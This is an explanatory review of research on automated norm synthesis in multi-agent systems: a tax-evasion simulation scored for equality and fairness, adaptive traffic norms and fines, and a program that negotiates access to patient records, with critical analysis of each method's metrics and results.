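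At the start, the Gini index is about a third, so equality scores 0.34. About a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest group by chance, so fairness scores −0.59.

Montes and Sierra combine the two values by multiplying their scores. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative as well, so that two failures do not count as a success. The product replaces the ranking or weighting of values that the earlier methods needed. It treats the two values equally, and a system can score well only if it does well on both.

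### What the search found

The search uses a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly selecting and recombining them. It starts with 100 norm systems that have random numbers in the blanks, and simulates each one 500 times for ten rounds. To choose a parent, it draws two systems at random and keeps the one with the higher score. It then blends the numbers of two parents to create new systems, keeps the five best old ones, and repeats the process. The algorithm needs only the scores, so it suits a problem where nobody has a formula for how a tax rate affects the final Gini index. However, it requires a lot of simulation, since one generation takes half a million rounds of taxation.

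The table gives the best systems Montes and Sierra report, with rates listed from the poorest group to the richest. The last column comes from a separate search that maximised the lower of the two scores.

| | Equality | Fairness | Both (product) | Both (lower score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
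| Detection (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| **Equality score** | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| **Fairness score** | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| **Product score** | −0.26 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The equality rules tax everyone at broadly similar rates and pay the money out fairly evenly. This narrows the gap between rich and poor. For example, under a flat tax of 27 per cent with equal payouts and no evaders, an agent with 90 pays 24.3 and an agent with 10 pays 2.7, but both get back about 14.2. The gap between them falls from 80 to about 58 in one round, and to less than 4 after ten rounds. Evaders benefit because they collect the same payouts but pay in only if they are caught. Montes and Sierra report a sample run in which most evaders ended up as the richest agents.

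Under the fairness rules, about 96 per cent of evaders end in the poorest group. With a fine of 56 per cent on top of these taxes, an evader caught in either of the two richest groups owes more than it owns, so it loses everything and falls into the poorest group. That group receives only 2 per cent of the fund, shared among 40 agents, which makes it very hard to climb out. Montes and Sierra, however, observe that neither the detection rate nor the fine is particularly large, and attribute the result mainly to moving money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders collect, to the middle.

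The poorest group has 40 places and there are ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members have paid every tax they owed. They share the same 2 per cent of the fund, but the fairness score does not count them. Montes and Sierra acknowledge this collateral harm, and suggest that the joint rules rely more heavily on fines because fines affect only evaders. The joint rules still give the poorest group just 2 per cent of the fund, and they tax the second-poorest group at 79 per cent. In real life, people might stop working at that rate, but the simulated agents do not work, and Montes and Sierra say that their model is not meant to represent real tax policy.

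The simulation reveals these side effects if someone examines more than the score. Asking people whether fining evaders promotes fairness would not have revealed them.

### Where the search stops

The algorithm stops early when it finds a system that scores above 0.9, but only to save computing time. Montes and Sierra did not choose 0.9 as the threshold that a binding norm needs, the score at which a tax system is good enough to impose on people. The search for the product never reached 0.9, and they still report its 0.66 as the optimum.

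Stopping the search early can also affect the rules themselves. The equality rules tax the richest group at 27 per cent and the second-richest at 35 per cent, for no obvious reason. Many other sets of rates probably score about as well, and a longer search might have found a better one. An agent in the second-richest group could fairly ask why it pays a higher rate than the richest group, and it would be a poor justification to answer that the search happened to stop there.

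### How much each norm contributes

A score for the whole system does not reveal which of its norms matter. Montes and Sierra therefore borrow the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. They treat the norm system as the team. Start with no norms in force, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the alignment changes when norm nᵢ joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders, or

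φᵢ(v) = Σ_S |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · [Algn(S ∪ {nᵢ}, v) − Algn(S, v)],

where S runs over all sets of the other norms, |S| is the number of norms in S and m is the total number of norms. With four norms there are 24 orders and eight such sets. The values add up to the difference between the alignment of the full system and the alignment with no norms.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both (product) |
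|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| **Sum** | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| **Improvement over no norms** | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The sum should equal the improvement. It does for equality and fairness, but the printed values for the product fall 0.05 short, more than rounding can explain.

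Redistribution, detection and the fine get almost the same credit for fairness, as one would expect if they work mainly in combination, since a fine does nothing unless somebody catches the evader. Taxes may still have an effect despite their zero in the last column. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with a Shapley value of zero has no effect if adding norms never lowers the score, but the joint rules fail that condition. Heavy taxes without detection probably help evaders, who keep their money while everyone else pays, and this may cancel out the benefit of the same taxes when combined with fines.

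The figures for equality are misleading for a different reason. Redistribution gets only 0.03, and Montes and Sierra conclude that the wealth gap shrinks as soon as the authority collects the taxes. But a flat tax by itself takes the same proportion from everyone, so it leaves the Gini index unchanged. In the worked example above, the equal payouts closed the gap.

At the airport, an absent norm is not in force. Here a norm's blanks always need numbers, so "removing" it means replacing its numbers with those of a *baseline* system. The baseline has no taxes, detection or fines, and it gives each group a fifth of the fund. Removing the redistribution norm therefore leaves equal payouts in place, and the 0.03 measures only how much better the optimised shares are than equal ones.

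Montes and Sierra recommend a baseline that leaves the society's initial state unchanged, and theirs does. Any other set of shares would do the same, because without taxes or fines there is no money to share out. A baseline that gave the entire fund to the richest group would also qualify, but it would make redistribution's calculated contribution to equality much larger. People using these numbers to decide which norm to repeal would first have to agree on what would replace it.

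### Can one tax code serve both values?

Montes and Sierra call a set of values *compatible to degree d* under a norm system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d, so the lowest alignment score sets the degree. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the equality rules, 0.60 under the fairness rules, 0.71 under the joint rules and 0.74 under the rules in the last column of the results. The rules in that column are the *compatibility maximising normative system*, which makes the lowest score as high as possible.

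Montes and Sierra (2021) conclude that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, while pursuing fairness is reasonably compatible with equality. But the equality rules raised fairness from −0.59, its score before there were any rules, to −0.28, which suggests a more favourable view of them. The share of evaders who were in the poorest group rose from a fifth to 36 per cent. The score is still negative because zero means that half of the evaders are in the poorest group, and there is no particular reason to treat one half as neutral.

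The choice of scale also affects which system counts as the most compatible. If the designer had measured equality as 1 − GI, which is just as natural and stays within the permitted range, the joint rules would score 0.855 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. The rules originally ranked most compatible would score 0.87 and 0.74. The joint rules would then rank higher, because their lower score is 0.855 rather than 0.74, even though no agent's wealth had changed.

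A society can also score fairly high on equality even if few people would call it equal. Montes and Sierra found that under the compatibility-maximising rules, the agents split into two classes, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, with all the evaders in the lower class. The Gini index is low because wealth varies little within each class.

### Fines that cannot deter

Governments fine tax evaders mainly to get people to pay their taxes. In the simulation, 190 agents always pay and ten always try to evade, whatever the detection rate and the fine, so a fine can take money from an evader but can't deter evasion. Montes and Sierra fixed the agents' behaviour to keep the example simple. They say that the method also works with agents that decide for themselves whether to comply, and they expect the best norms to depend on how those agents decide. Other simulations adjust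 penalties to agents that have their own preferences.

Even an agent that did weigh up the risk would have little reason to pay. The 2021 paper describes the penalty as the evaded tax plus a percentage, which suggests that the fine is a percentage of that tax. If p is the probability of detection and f the fine, an evader then expects to pay at most p · (1 + f) times the tax it owes. Under the equality rules this is 0.44 × 1.61, or about 71 per cent of the tax, so evading is cheaper than paying. Even with both numbers at their limits, the evader would expect to pay exactly what it owed, because ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. The calculation covers only one round. Under the fairness rules, an agent that thought further ahead might still pay, for fear of being ruined and stuck in the poorest group.

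The definition of fairness causes a deeper problem because it counts the poverty of evaders as a success. If a warning letter persuaded all ten evaders to pay their taxes from the first round onwards, they would do about as well as everyone else. Roughly two of them would then finish in the poorest group, and fairness would score −0.6. If all ten finished in that group, it would score 1. A search that maximises this score would therefore favour penalties that impoverish evaders over a penalty that deters all evasion.

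The formula also does not distinguish between an agent that evaded one small payment and one that cheated in every round, or between an evader that became poor through fines and one that started poor and was never caught. About two evaders are in the poorest group before the simulation starts, and they already count towards fairness. An evader in the second-poorest group lowers the score as much as one that has become the richest agent in the society.

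A designer could have defined fairness as the share of all taxes due that agents pay. If agents responded to incentives, deterring evasion would raise that score, but taking all of an evader's money would not. Neither definition follows from the word "fairness", and Montes and Sierra deliberately give the designer full control over what each value means. They argue that values are too abstract to compute with, whereas a specific goal can be checked against the state of the society.

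They have a point, because the definition is public and anyone can work out that it rewards ruining people. But the agents in the example cannot object to it, since Montes and Sierra assume that the agents have no part in making the norms. They describe the evaluator as something like a tax authority, which can observe everyone's wealth and sets the targets. The method finds a way to reach the targets, but the right to set them and to tax people accordingly has to come from elsewhere.

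### More values and a choice among the survivors

Combining two scores into one product requires a decision about how the values trade off. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, postpone that decision by treating each value as a separate objective. They search for *undominated* norm systems. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one, so any system that does better than an undominated one on some value must do worse on another. The set of all undominated systems is the *Pareto front*.

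They kept the tax example and tried it with equality and fairness alone, and then with five values held by different parts of the society:

| Held by | Objective |
|---|---|
| Government | Equality |
| Group 1 (poorest) | A low tax rate for group 1 |
| Group 2 | None |
| Group 3 | Fairness, as evaders' poverty |
| Group 4 | The largest possible gain for group 4, relative to the common fund |
| Group 5 (richest) | The largest possible share of total wealth for group 5 |

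The experiment gives Group 2 no values, to show what happens to people who have none. Three of the other objectives are closer to interests than to moral values, but the search still gives equality and the richest group's wish to own as much as possible the same standing.

Riad and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each and compared the sets of systems that they found. *Hypervolume* measures how much of the space beyond a worst-case point a set covers, so higher is better. *IGD+* measures how far the set falls short of the best systems that any of the algorithms found, so lower is better. These are the averages:

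| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

NSGA-II had the best averages with two values, although SPEA2 and MOEA/DD were statistically tied with it on hypervolume. MOEA/DD was the best choice with five values. MOMBI2 failed badly with two values but did well with five, so a designer cannot assume that an algorithm that works for a small set of values will work for a larger one, or vice versa.

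A better algorithm produces a better set of options but doesn't help to choose among them. None of the four systems that Montes and Sierra found dominates another. In a weighted sum of the two scores, the fairness rules score highest once fairness weighs more than 2.2 times as much as equality, and the equality rules score highest once equality weighs nearly five times as much as fairness. Between those points, the joint rules score highest almost throughout. As in the litter game, ranking one value above the other doesn't settle the choice, because weighing equality twice as much as fairness selects the joint rules, while weighing it ten times as much selects the equality rules and lets evaders get rich.

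Being undominated is also weak evidence that a system is good. An earlier version of the paper by Riad and colleagues lists the best system on the front for each objective. The one that does best for the richest group leaves that fifth of the population with 99.9 per cent of all wealth and taxes the poorest group at 98 per cent. It is on the front because no other system they found gives the rich a larger share without doing worse on another objective. Some of that version's numbers are unreliable, since its fairness scores reach 7 on a scale that ends at 1. But the system's equality score of −0.60 is consistent with those wealth shares, because a society in which one fifth shares nearly everything equally has a Gini index of about 0.8.

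In that version, Riad and colleagues say that decision-makers have to choose from the set by giving some objectives priority over others. In the later version, the simulated citizens vote. Each citizen picks one norm at random as its priority and votes for the system with the highest number for that norm. If the norm is taxation or redistribution, the citizen uses the number for its own wealth group. The system with the most votes wins.

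Taken literally, this means that a citizen who gives priority to taxation votes for the highest tax on its own group. The winning system in the five-value experiment looks like the result of such a vote. It taxes the poorest group, whose only objective was a low tax rate, at 71 per cent, the highest rate of any group. Group 2, which had no values to defend, pays the lowest rate, at 12 per cent. The winning system also breaks the rules of the example. It catches 96 per cent of evaders although the limit is one half, and its payouts add up to 372 per cent of the common fund. The systems chosen in the two-value experiment have the same faults, so the reported improvement over Montes and Sierra's results does not rest on a fair comparison.

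Letting the citizens choose is still sensible, because they have to live under the rules. A more meaningful vote would ask each citizen to compare how the systems affect what it cares about. Because their interests are so opposed, the winning tax code might have the support of only one group in five, and the citizens would have to agree beforehand whether that is enough to bind the rest.

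## Simulated traffic: keeping rules that work and adjusting their penalties

The tax search finished before its rules took effect, and its evaders behaved the same way whatever the fine. Two groups of researchers have written programs that revise norms in simulated traffic while the agents are running. One group's program adds and withdraws norms according to the collisions that follow. The other group's program keeps the norms and changes the fines, and its simulated drivers decide whether speeding is worth the fine.

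Both programs pursue an objective that cannot itself be a norm. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) points out that a city may want to avoid collisions but can't prohibit them, because drivers do not directly control whether they collide. A norm has to regulate something drivers do control, such as stopping or keeping to a speed, and it may take experience to learn whether the norm reduces collisions.

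### From a collision to a norm

Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, introduced a program called IRON, which starts with no norms at all. It observes a junction of two roads on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Cars move one cell per time step, or *tick*, and three new cars enter at every tick, so the traffic is dense. At each tick, IRON goes through five steps:

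1. It compares views of the junction before and after the tick, and uses a function supplied by the designer to detect conflicts, in this case collisions.
2. For each collision, it creates a norm for the situation just before it. The norm describes what a car saw to its left, in front and to its right, and obliges any car that sees the same to stop.
3. It checks which cars obeyed or violated the existing norms, and whether they then collided.
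4. It merges norms that work well and withdraws those that work badly.
5. It broadcasts the current norms to the cars.

The designer still determines which norms are possible, but nobody has to list the candidates as the airport authority did. Each of the three cells can contain a car heading in one of four directions, contain nothing, or be left open, so there are 6³ = 216 possible norms and more than 10⁶⁵ possible norm systems.

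### Effective and necessary

IRON keeps two scores for each norm. *Effectiveness* measures how often cars that obey the norm avoid a collision, and *necessity* measures how often cars that violate it have one. With the weights that Morales and colleagues chose, the latest evidence gives

effectiveness = (safe obedience) / (safe obedience + 5 × obedience followed by a collision)

necessity = (2 × violations followed by a collision) / (2 × violations followed by a collision + harmless violations),

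where each term is a number of cases. IRON then updates the running score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest evidence.

The designer sets α between 0 and 1. A high α makes the score respond quickly to recent events.

IRON withdraws a norm if either score stays below 0.2 over a period. If both scores stay at 0.6 or above for every specific version of a general norm, it replaces those versions with the general norm. For example, one norm may require a car to stop when the cells to its left, in front and to its right all contain cars heading right, and another may require the same when the right-hand cell is empty and the other two are unchanged. IRON can merge them into a norm that ignores the right-hand cell. If the general norm later performs badly, IRON splits it again and withdraws only the versions that fail. To allow for fluctuations, IRON adds the typical deviation to the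 scores before comparing them with 0.2, and subtracts it before comparing them with 0.6.

The airport method lacked explicit thresholds like these, which translate into collision rates. Leaving fluctuations aside, IRON withdraws a norm if more than 44 per cent of the cars that obey it collide, or if fewer than one violation in nine leads to a collision. On a real road, the second limit would remove useful rules. Most drivers who run a red light don't crash, so IRON would classify the rule against doing so as unnecessary. Morales and colleagues chose the numbers for a crowded simulation in which crashes harm no one, and a city would have to choose its own.

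IRON can measure a norm's necessity only if cars break that norm. If every car obeyed it, IRON could not distinguish a vital norm from a pointless one. In the experiments, each car violated norms with a fixed probability of at least 10 per cent.

### The norms IRON kept

In 100 simulations with a violation rate of 30 per cent, IRON always settled on a stable norm system that prevented collisions as long as cars obeyed it. The average effectiveness was 0.90 and the average necessity 0.73. Morales and colleagues describe one run in detail. The first collision happened at tick 13. IRON created its last norm at tick 3,215 and made its last merger at tick 3,349, which left four norms:

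| A car must stop if it sees | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A car on its left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cars on its left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cars in front and on its right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Effectiveness stays below 1 because IRON counts a collision against every norm involved when it can't determine which one was responsible. The last norm is in effect a rule to keep one's distance. Most violations of it are harmless, but Morales and colleagues say that cars should obey it "just in case". A necessity of 0.33 corresponds to a collision in about one in five violations. If IRON had weighted harmful and harmless violations equally, the score would have been about 0.2, and the norm would have been close to being withdrawn.

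Cars following the four norms took 27 ticks on average to cross the grid, compared with 19 without any stops and 46 with traffic lights. However, the lights were a slow set that let only one of the four approach lanes move at a time, whereas real signals often let opposite directions go together.

IRON reached a stable norm system in every run with violation rates up to 50 per cent. It did so less often at higher rates, and never above 80 per cent. At rates below 50 per cent, 100 runs produced about 20 different norm systems, so the rules drivers get depend partly on which accidents happen first. This is acceptable for a coordination problem, in which several sets of rules may work equally well.

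Later versions were designed to produce shorter rule books. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues made having few, simple norms an aim in itself in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, and continued this in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*. Drivers can remember a short rule book more easily, but they must still be willing to follow it.

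### Learning whether obedience helps

IRON's cars break norms at random and without penalty. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) uses fines to give drivers a reason to obey. Its cars circle a two-lane ring road with a speed limit, and a city council wants to keep the average lap short and the number of halted cars low. The program can set a different fine, from 0 to 3, for each of four contexts, defined by whether traffic is light or heavy and whether there is an obstacle on the road.

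There are four types of driver. Three prefer to drive fast and will pay at most 2, 1 or 0 for it. Dell'Anna and colleagues call them brave rich, brave middle-class and brave poor. The fourth type is cautious and prefers to drive slowly. From these budgets, the program can calculate the largest share of drivers who would have a reason to speed at each fine:

| Fine | Equal numbers of each type | 75% cautious | 75% brave rich |
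|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are upper limits, since a driver who wants to speed may be stuck behind a slower car.

The budgets don't show whether less speeding would help the council, so the program trains a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another. The network uses records of the context, whether drivers obeyed the limit, and whether the council's objectives were met. It estimates how likely the objectives are to be met in each context when drivers obey and when they don't.

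Here is a constructed example. Suppose that in heavy traffic the objectives are met 90 per cent of the time when drivers obey and 50 per cent when they speed. At a fine of 1, half of the drivers speed, so the overall probability is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If the council wants at least 0.8, the program has to revise the fine. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two strategies for doing this. The *synergy* strategy determines only whether obeying or speeding goes with better results, and tries the nearest new fine that should move drivers in that direction. The *sensitivity* strategy also calculates how far behaviour has to change:

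0.7 + (0.5 − 0.9) × Δ ≥ 0.8,

where Δ is the change in the share of drivers who speed. The solution is Δ ≤ −0.25, so the share has to fall from 50 to 25 per cent. With equal numbers of each type, a fine of 2 should achieve this.

The network can treat an effect as a cause. In a traffic jam, everybody obeys the speed limit because nobody can break it, so obedience may be correlated with long laps and halted cars even though it didn't cause them. The program might then lower the fine. Recording whether traffic is heavy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. However, the program also measures what happens under each new fine, so a wrong inference should mostly just waste time.

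Full obedience is not always best for the council. In one scenario, with mostly cautious drivers and a very low limit of 3 metres per second, only 10 of the 256 combinations of fines met the council's objectives well enough. Under all ten, some drivers still sped whenever the road was clear of obstacles, and between 9 and 17 per cent sped when there was an obstacle in light traffic.

### How much the extra information helped

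Averaged over six scenarios, the sensitivity strategy needed 4.98 steps to find an acceptable combination of fines and the synergy strategy 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the traffic data needed 92.39 on average. That makes the new strategies look very good, but the three methods are poor benchmarks, since simply picking untried combinations at random would often have been faster. If K of the 256 combinations are acceptable, random picking needs (256 − K)/(K + 1) changes on average. The paper gives K for five of the scenarios:

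| Drivers and speed limit | Acceptable combinations | Random picking | Synergy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, 3 m/s | 73 | 2.5 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| Equal numbers, 8 m/s | 17 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mostly cautious, 3 m/s | 10 | 22.4 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Mostly cautious, 8 m/s | 49 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Mostly brave rich, 8 m/s | 65 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Sensitivity beats random picking in four of the five and synergy in only two. The comparison is approximate because the published step counts include returns to earlier combinations.

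Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz extended the method in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) to two norms at once, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. They ran 12 experiments with six strategies. The most reliable was a version of sensitivity that accounts for how changes in both kinds of violation combine. It averaged 12 steps in the hardest experiment, where only 3 of 256 combinations were acceptable, while the other five strategies averaged between 21 and 52.

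In that experiment, a random search would find an acceptable combination after about 63 changes on average, or a quarter of the total. The 2020 paper says it would have explored 98.8 per cent of the combinations, but that figure is the share that are unacceptable. The best strategy is about five times as fast as random search in this hardest case, which is still a useful gain. In the easiest case, with 96 acceptable combinations, random search needs fewer than two changes, so there was little left to improve.

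The required probability of meeting the objectives also varied, from 0.99 in five of the 12 experiments to 0.5 in one. Dell'Anna and colleagues chose these thresholds to make the search easier or harder, which is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but a council would have to decide how often it can tolerate traffic jams.

Sometimes no fine can make a badly chosen rule work. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the same kind of data to revise the norms themselves, which are conditional prohibitions with deadlines.

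### What deters a driver

In these experiments, the program detects every violation. Real cameras miss some, and drivers know it. Suppose a driver gains 10 by speeding and the cameras catch speeding drivers with a probability of 0.2. If the fine is f, speeding is worth

10 − 0.2 × f

to the driver on average. This is negative only if f is above 50. In general, a fine deters a driver who weighs gains and losses in this way if

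f > g / p,

where g is the driver's gain from the violation and p the probability of detection.

| Driver's gain | Probability of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 150 |

The stakeholders' ranking of values does not appear in the formula. Suppose a town's residents move safety from third place to first. The driver still gains 10 from speeding, and the cameras still catch one speeding driver in five. If the fine is 40, speeding is worth 2 on average and the driver will speed, even if every resident considers safety the highest value. The new ranking might persuade the town to buy more cameras or accept a higher fine, and either could stop the driver. But the town can't calculate the fine it needs from the ranking, because that fine depends on how much drivers gain and how often the cameras catch them.

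Speeding may be worth less than 10 to a driver who is also a resident and cares about safety. A lower fine would then be enough to deter that driver, but not necessarily others. A van driver with a late delivery, for example, may live in another town and have had no part in the ranking.

Detection also matters a great deal on the ring road. A fine of 3 stops the brave rich drivers, who will pay at most 2, because they are certain to be fined. With a detection probability of 0.2, the same fine would cost them only 0.6 on average. If they compared that average with their budget, they would speed at every fine Dell'Anna and colleagues tried, and the council would need a fine above 10 to stop them. The 2019 paper acknowledges that monitoring is often imperfect in practice and leaves this for future work.

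How often a driver has to pay also matters. In the simulation, a car that has paid a fine can break the same norm for free until it completes its lap. A driver can therefore pay one fine to drive fast for the lap, and has no reason to slow down after paying.

The program also needs estimates of the drivers' budgets. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume these are accurate, and suggest that drivers in some systems could declare their preferences before joining. But a driver who wants low fines has a reason to claim that even a small fine would be enough to stop them speeding. The program could later detect that more drivers were speeding than the declared budgets imply, but only after setting the wrong fine.

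Some norms need no fine because drivers who break them end up worse off anyway. If everyone else gives way to cars from the left, a driver who doesn't may cause a crash and lose more time than stopping would have taken. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) describes a search for norms with this property. The program treats encounters between cars as games, calculates how well cars do under each norm, and lets the more successful norms spread. A norm system is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone has adopted it, a few cars that switch to other norms do no better, so those norms can't displace it. Stability also depends on the drivers' preferences. The researchers varied how strongly cars dislike collisions and tested whether the norms adapted. A driver of an old, dented van may care less about a scratch than about a minute's delay, so a norm that is stable among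 careful owners might not be stable among van drivers.

### Objectives, victims and wealth

Within these simulations, the evidence that a norm or a fine works is quite strong. IRON's norms prevented collisions among cars that obeyed them, and the ring-road program tests each combination of fines before accepting it. Such simulations can correct people's intuitions, for example by showing that traffic may get worse when everyone obeys a very low speed limit. But they test norms only against the objective the designer entered.

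On the ring road, the council's objectives are short laps and few halted cars, and neither accounts for accidents. If speeding in light traffic shortened laps without halting other cars, the program would lower the fine for it, even in a town that ranks safety first. The norms are a speed limit and a safety distance, so residents could assume that the program adjusts the fines to protect them. Adding accidents as a third objective would be simple, but someone would have to notice that it was missing and decide how many accidents are acceptable. Pedestrians would want a say in that number, but the simulation does not include them.

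The fines can also be unfair even if they achieve the council's objectives. In the scenario with mostly cautious drivers, the acceptable rate of speeding past an obstacle in light traffic was 9 to 17 per cent. Given the drivers' budgets, a fine of 1 or 2 should produce roughly that rate. At a fine of 2, only the brave rich drivers speed, and the brave poor, who want to drive just as fast, have to slow down. A council could make fines proportional to income, as Finland does for serious speeding offences, or decide that the inequality is acceptable. It can't use the traffic data to choose between these options, because lap times are the same whoever is speeding.

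Learning on a real road would also harm drivers. IRON proposes a norm only after a collision and needs further violations and collisions to find out whether the norm is necessary. The ring-road program may try a dozen sets of fines before it finds one that works, and drivers would meanwhile pay fines that the program later rejects. The obvious solution is to learn the norms in a simulation and then apply them to the road, but their success would depend on whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

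If the program keeps adjusting fines in real traffic, drivers need to know the current fine before they decide whether to speed. This is necessary for deterrence, and raising a penalty after the offence is unfair. The council also needs the legal power to impose the fines. It could vote for a range, such as 20 to 100 euros, let the program set the fine within it, and display the current amount on a sign above the road. A driver who objected to the range could then complain to the councillors who voted for it.

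## Negotiated norms: agreement among parties with different values

On the ring road, the council decides and the drivers only respond. In a negotiation, the affected parties help write the norm. Each party keeps its own values, so nobody has to merge the different value systems, and a norm takes effect only when all the parties accept it.

Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, describe a program that negotiates norms in this way. In their main example, a government agency wants access to medical records for national security, but a hospital wants to protect its patients' privacy.

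### Revising an offer one step at a time

A norm in Nova specifies who acts, whom they answer to, under what condition, and what the action is. It can be a commitment (an obligation), a prohibition or an authorisation. An authorisation is stronger than an ordinary permission, because whoever grants it has to make the action possible. If a hospital authorises an officer to see a record and the officer then can't access it, the hospital has violated the norm.

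The parties share a vocabulary of roles, actions and values. Each party also privately lists which actions and conditions promote or demote each value, and which of two options serves a value better. For example, written consent serves privacy better than verbal consent because it stays on record, but verbal consent serves patient safety better because it is easier to get in an emergency. Each party gives its values weights that add up to 1.

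An agent answers an offer by revising it. It can change the type of norm, the people involved, or the condition or action. To score a revision, it adds the weight of every value that the new version serves better and subtracts the weight of every value that it serves worse. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. Narrowing access from the whole agency to a single officer is better for privacy and worse for security, so it scores

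0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

For an agency with the opposite weights, the same revision scores −0.4.

The agent links such revisions into a graph that starts from the other side's first offer. An offer's score is the highest total along any path that leads to it. People therefore don't have to rate every possible norm in advance, but the score depends on how finely the vocabulary is divided. If the vocabulary had a role between "agency" and "officer", such as "investigation team", the hospital could narrow access in two steps and score 0.8 for the same result.

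### Four offers about patient records

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate the process with this exchange:

| Offer | Made by | Proposed norm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency | The agency may access patient records | Opening offer |
| 2 | Hospital | The agency must not access patient records | Authorisation became prohibition |
| 3 | Agency | The agency may access patient records if there is a national security case | Authorisation restored, condition added |
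| 4 | Hospital | A government officer may access patient records if there is a national security case | Agency narrowed to one officer |

The last norm is neither side's first choice, and neither proposed it at the start. A method that selects from a fixed list could have chosen it only if somebody had already thought of it.

The parties take turns until a shared deadline. At each turn, a party can accept the latest offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. The hospital's program begins with the offers it ranks highest, at the far end of its graph, and moves back towards the start as time runs out. (The printed formula does the reverse, apparently because it uses elapsed time instead of remaining time.) Among equally good offers at the same distance, the program picks the one most similar to the other side's latest proposal. It accepts an offer that scores at least as high as the one it was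 about to make.

This acceptance rule is a threshold that changes over time, so the hospital may reject a norm in the first minute and accept it in the fourth, even though its values and the norm stay the same.

The program also has no minimum below which it would reject a deal. As described, its target at the deadline is the start of the graph, which is the other side's opening offer. An agency that opened by demanding unrestricted access could therefore get it by repeating the demand until the deadline. A hospital using the program would need to add its own limit.

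### Sixteen students against the program

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students, who played the agency while a program played the hospital. Seven students had a "challenging" task, which was to obtain access without conditions. The other nine had a "concession" task, which required only that one officer could get access by presenting a national security case. Each negotiation covered a single norm and could last up to five minutes.

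Every student also negotiated against a baseline program, which started with its best offer and conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left. If several offers were equally far along the graph, the program picked one at random. In the results below, *social welfare* is the average of the two sides' scores for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

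| | Nova | Baseline | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenging task** | | | |
| Social welfare | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 0.61 |
| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 0.71 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 0.83 |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 0.07 |
| **Concession task** | | | |
| Social welfare | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rounds | 8.56 | 9.78 | 0.23 |
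| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 7.78 | 4.56 | 1.09 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.78 | 3.33 | 0.82 |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.00 | 0.48 |

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster, but the differences in welfare (p = 0.08 and 0.09) and in rounds (p = 0.27 and 0.37) are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Only the ratings of collaboration and transparency in the concession task are significant. The transparency rating is based on one statement, that the opponent negotiated in a way that made sense to the student.

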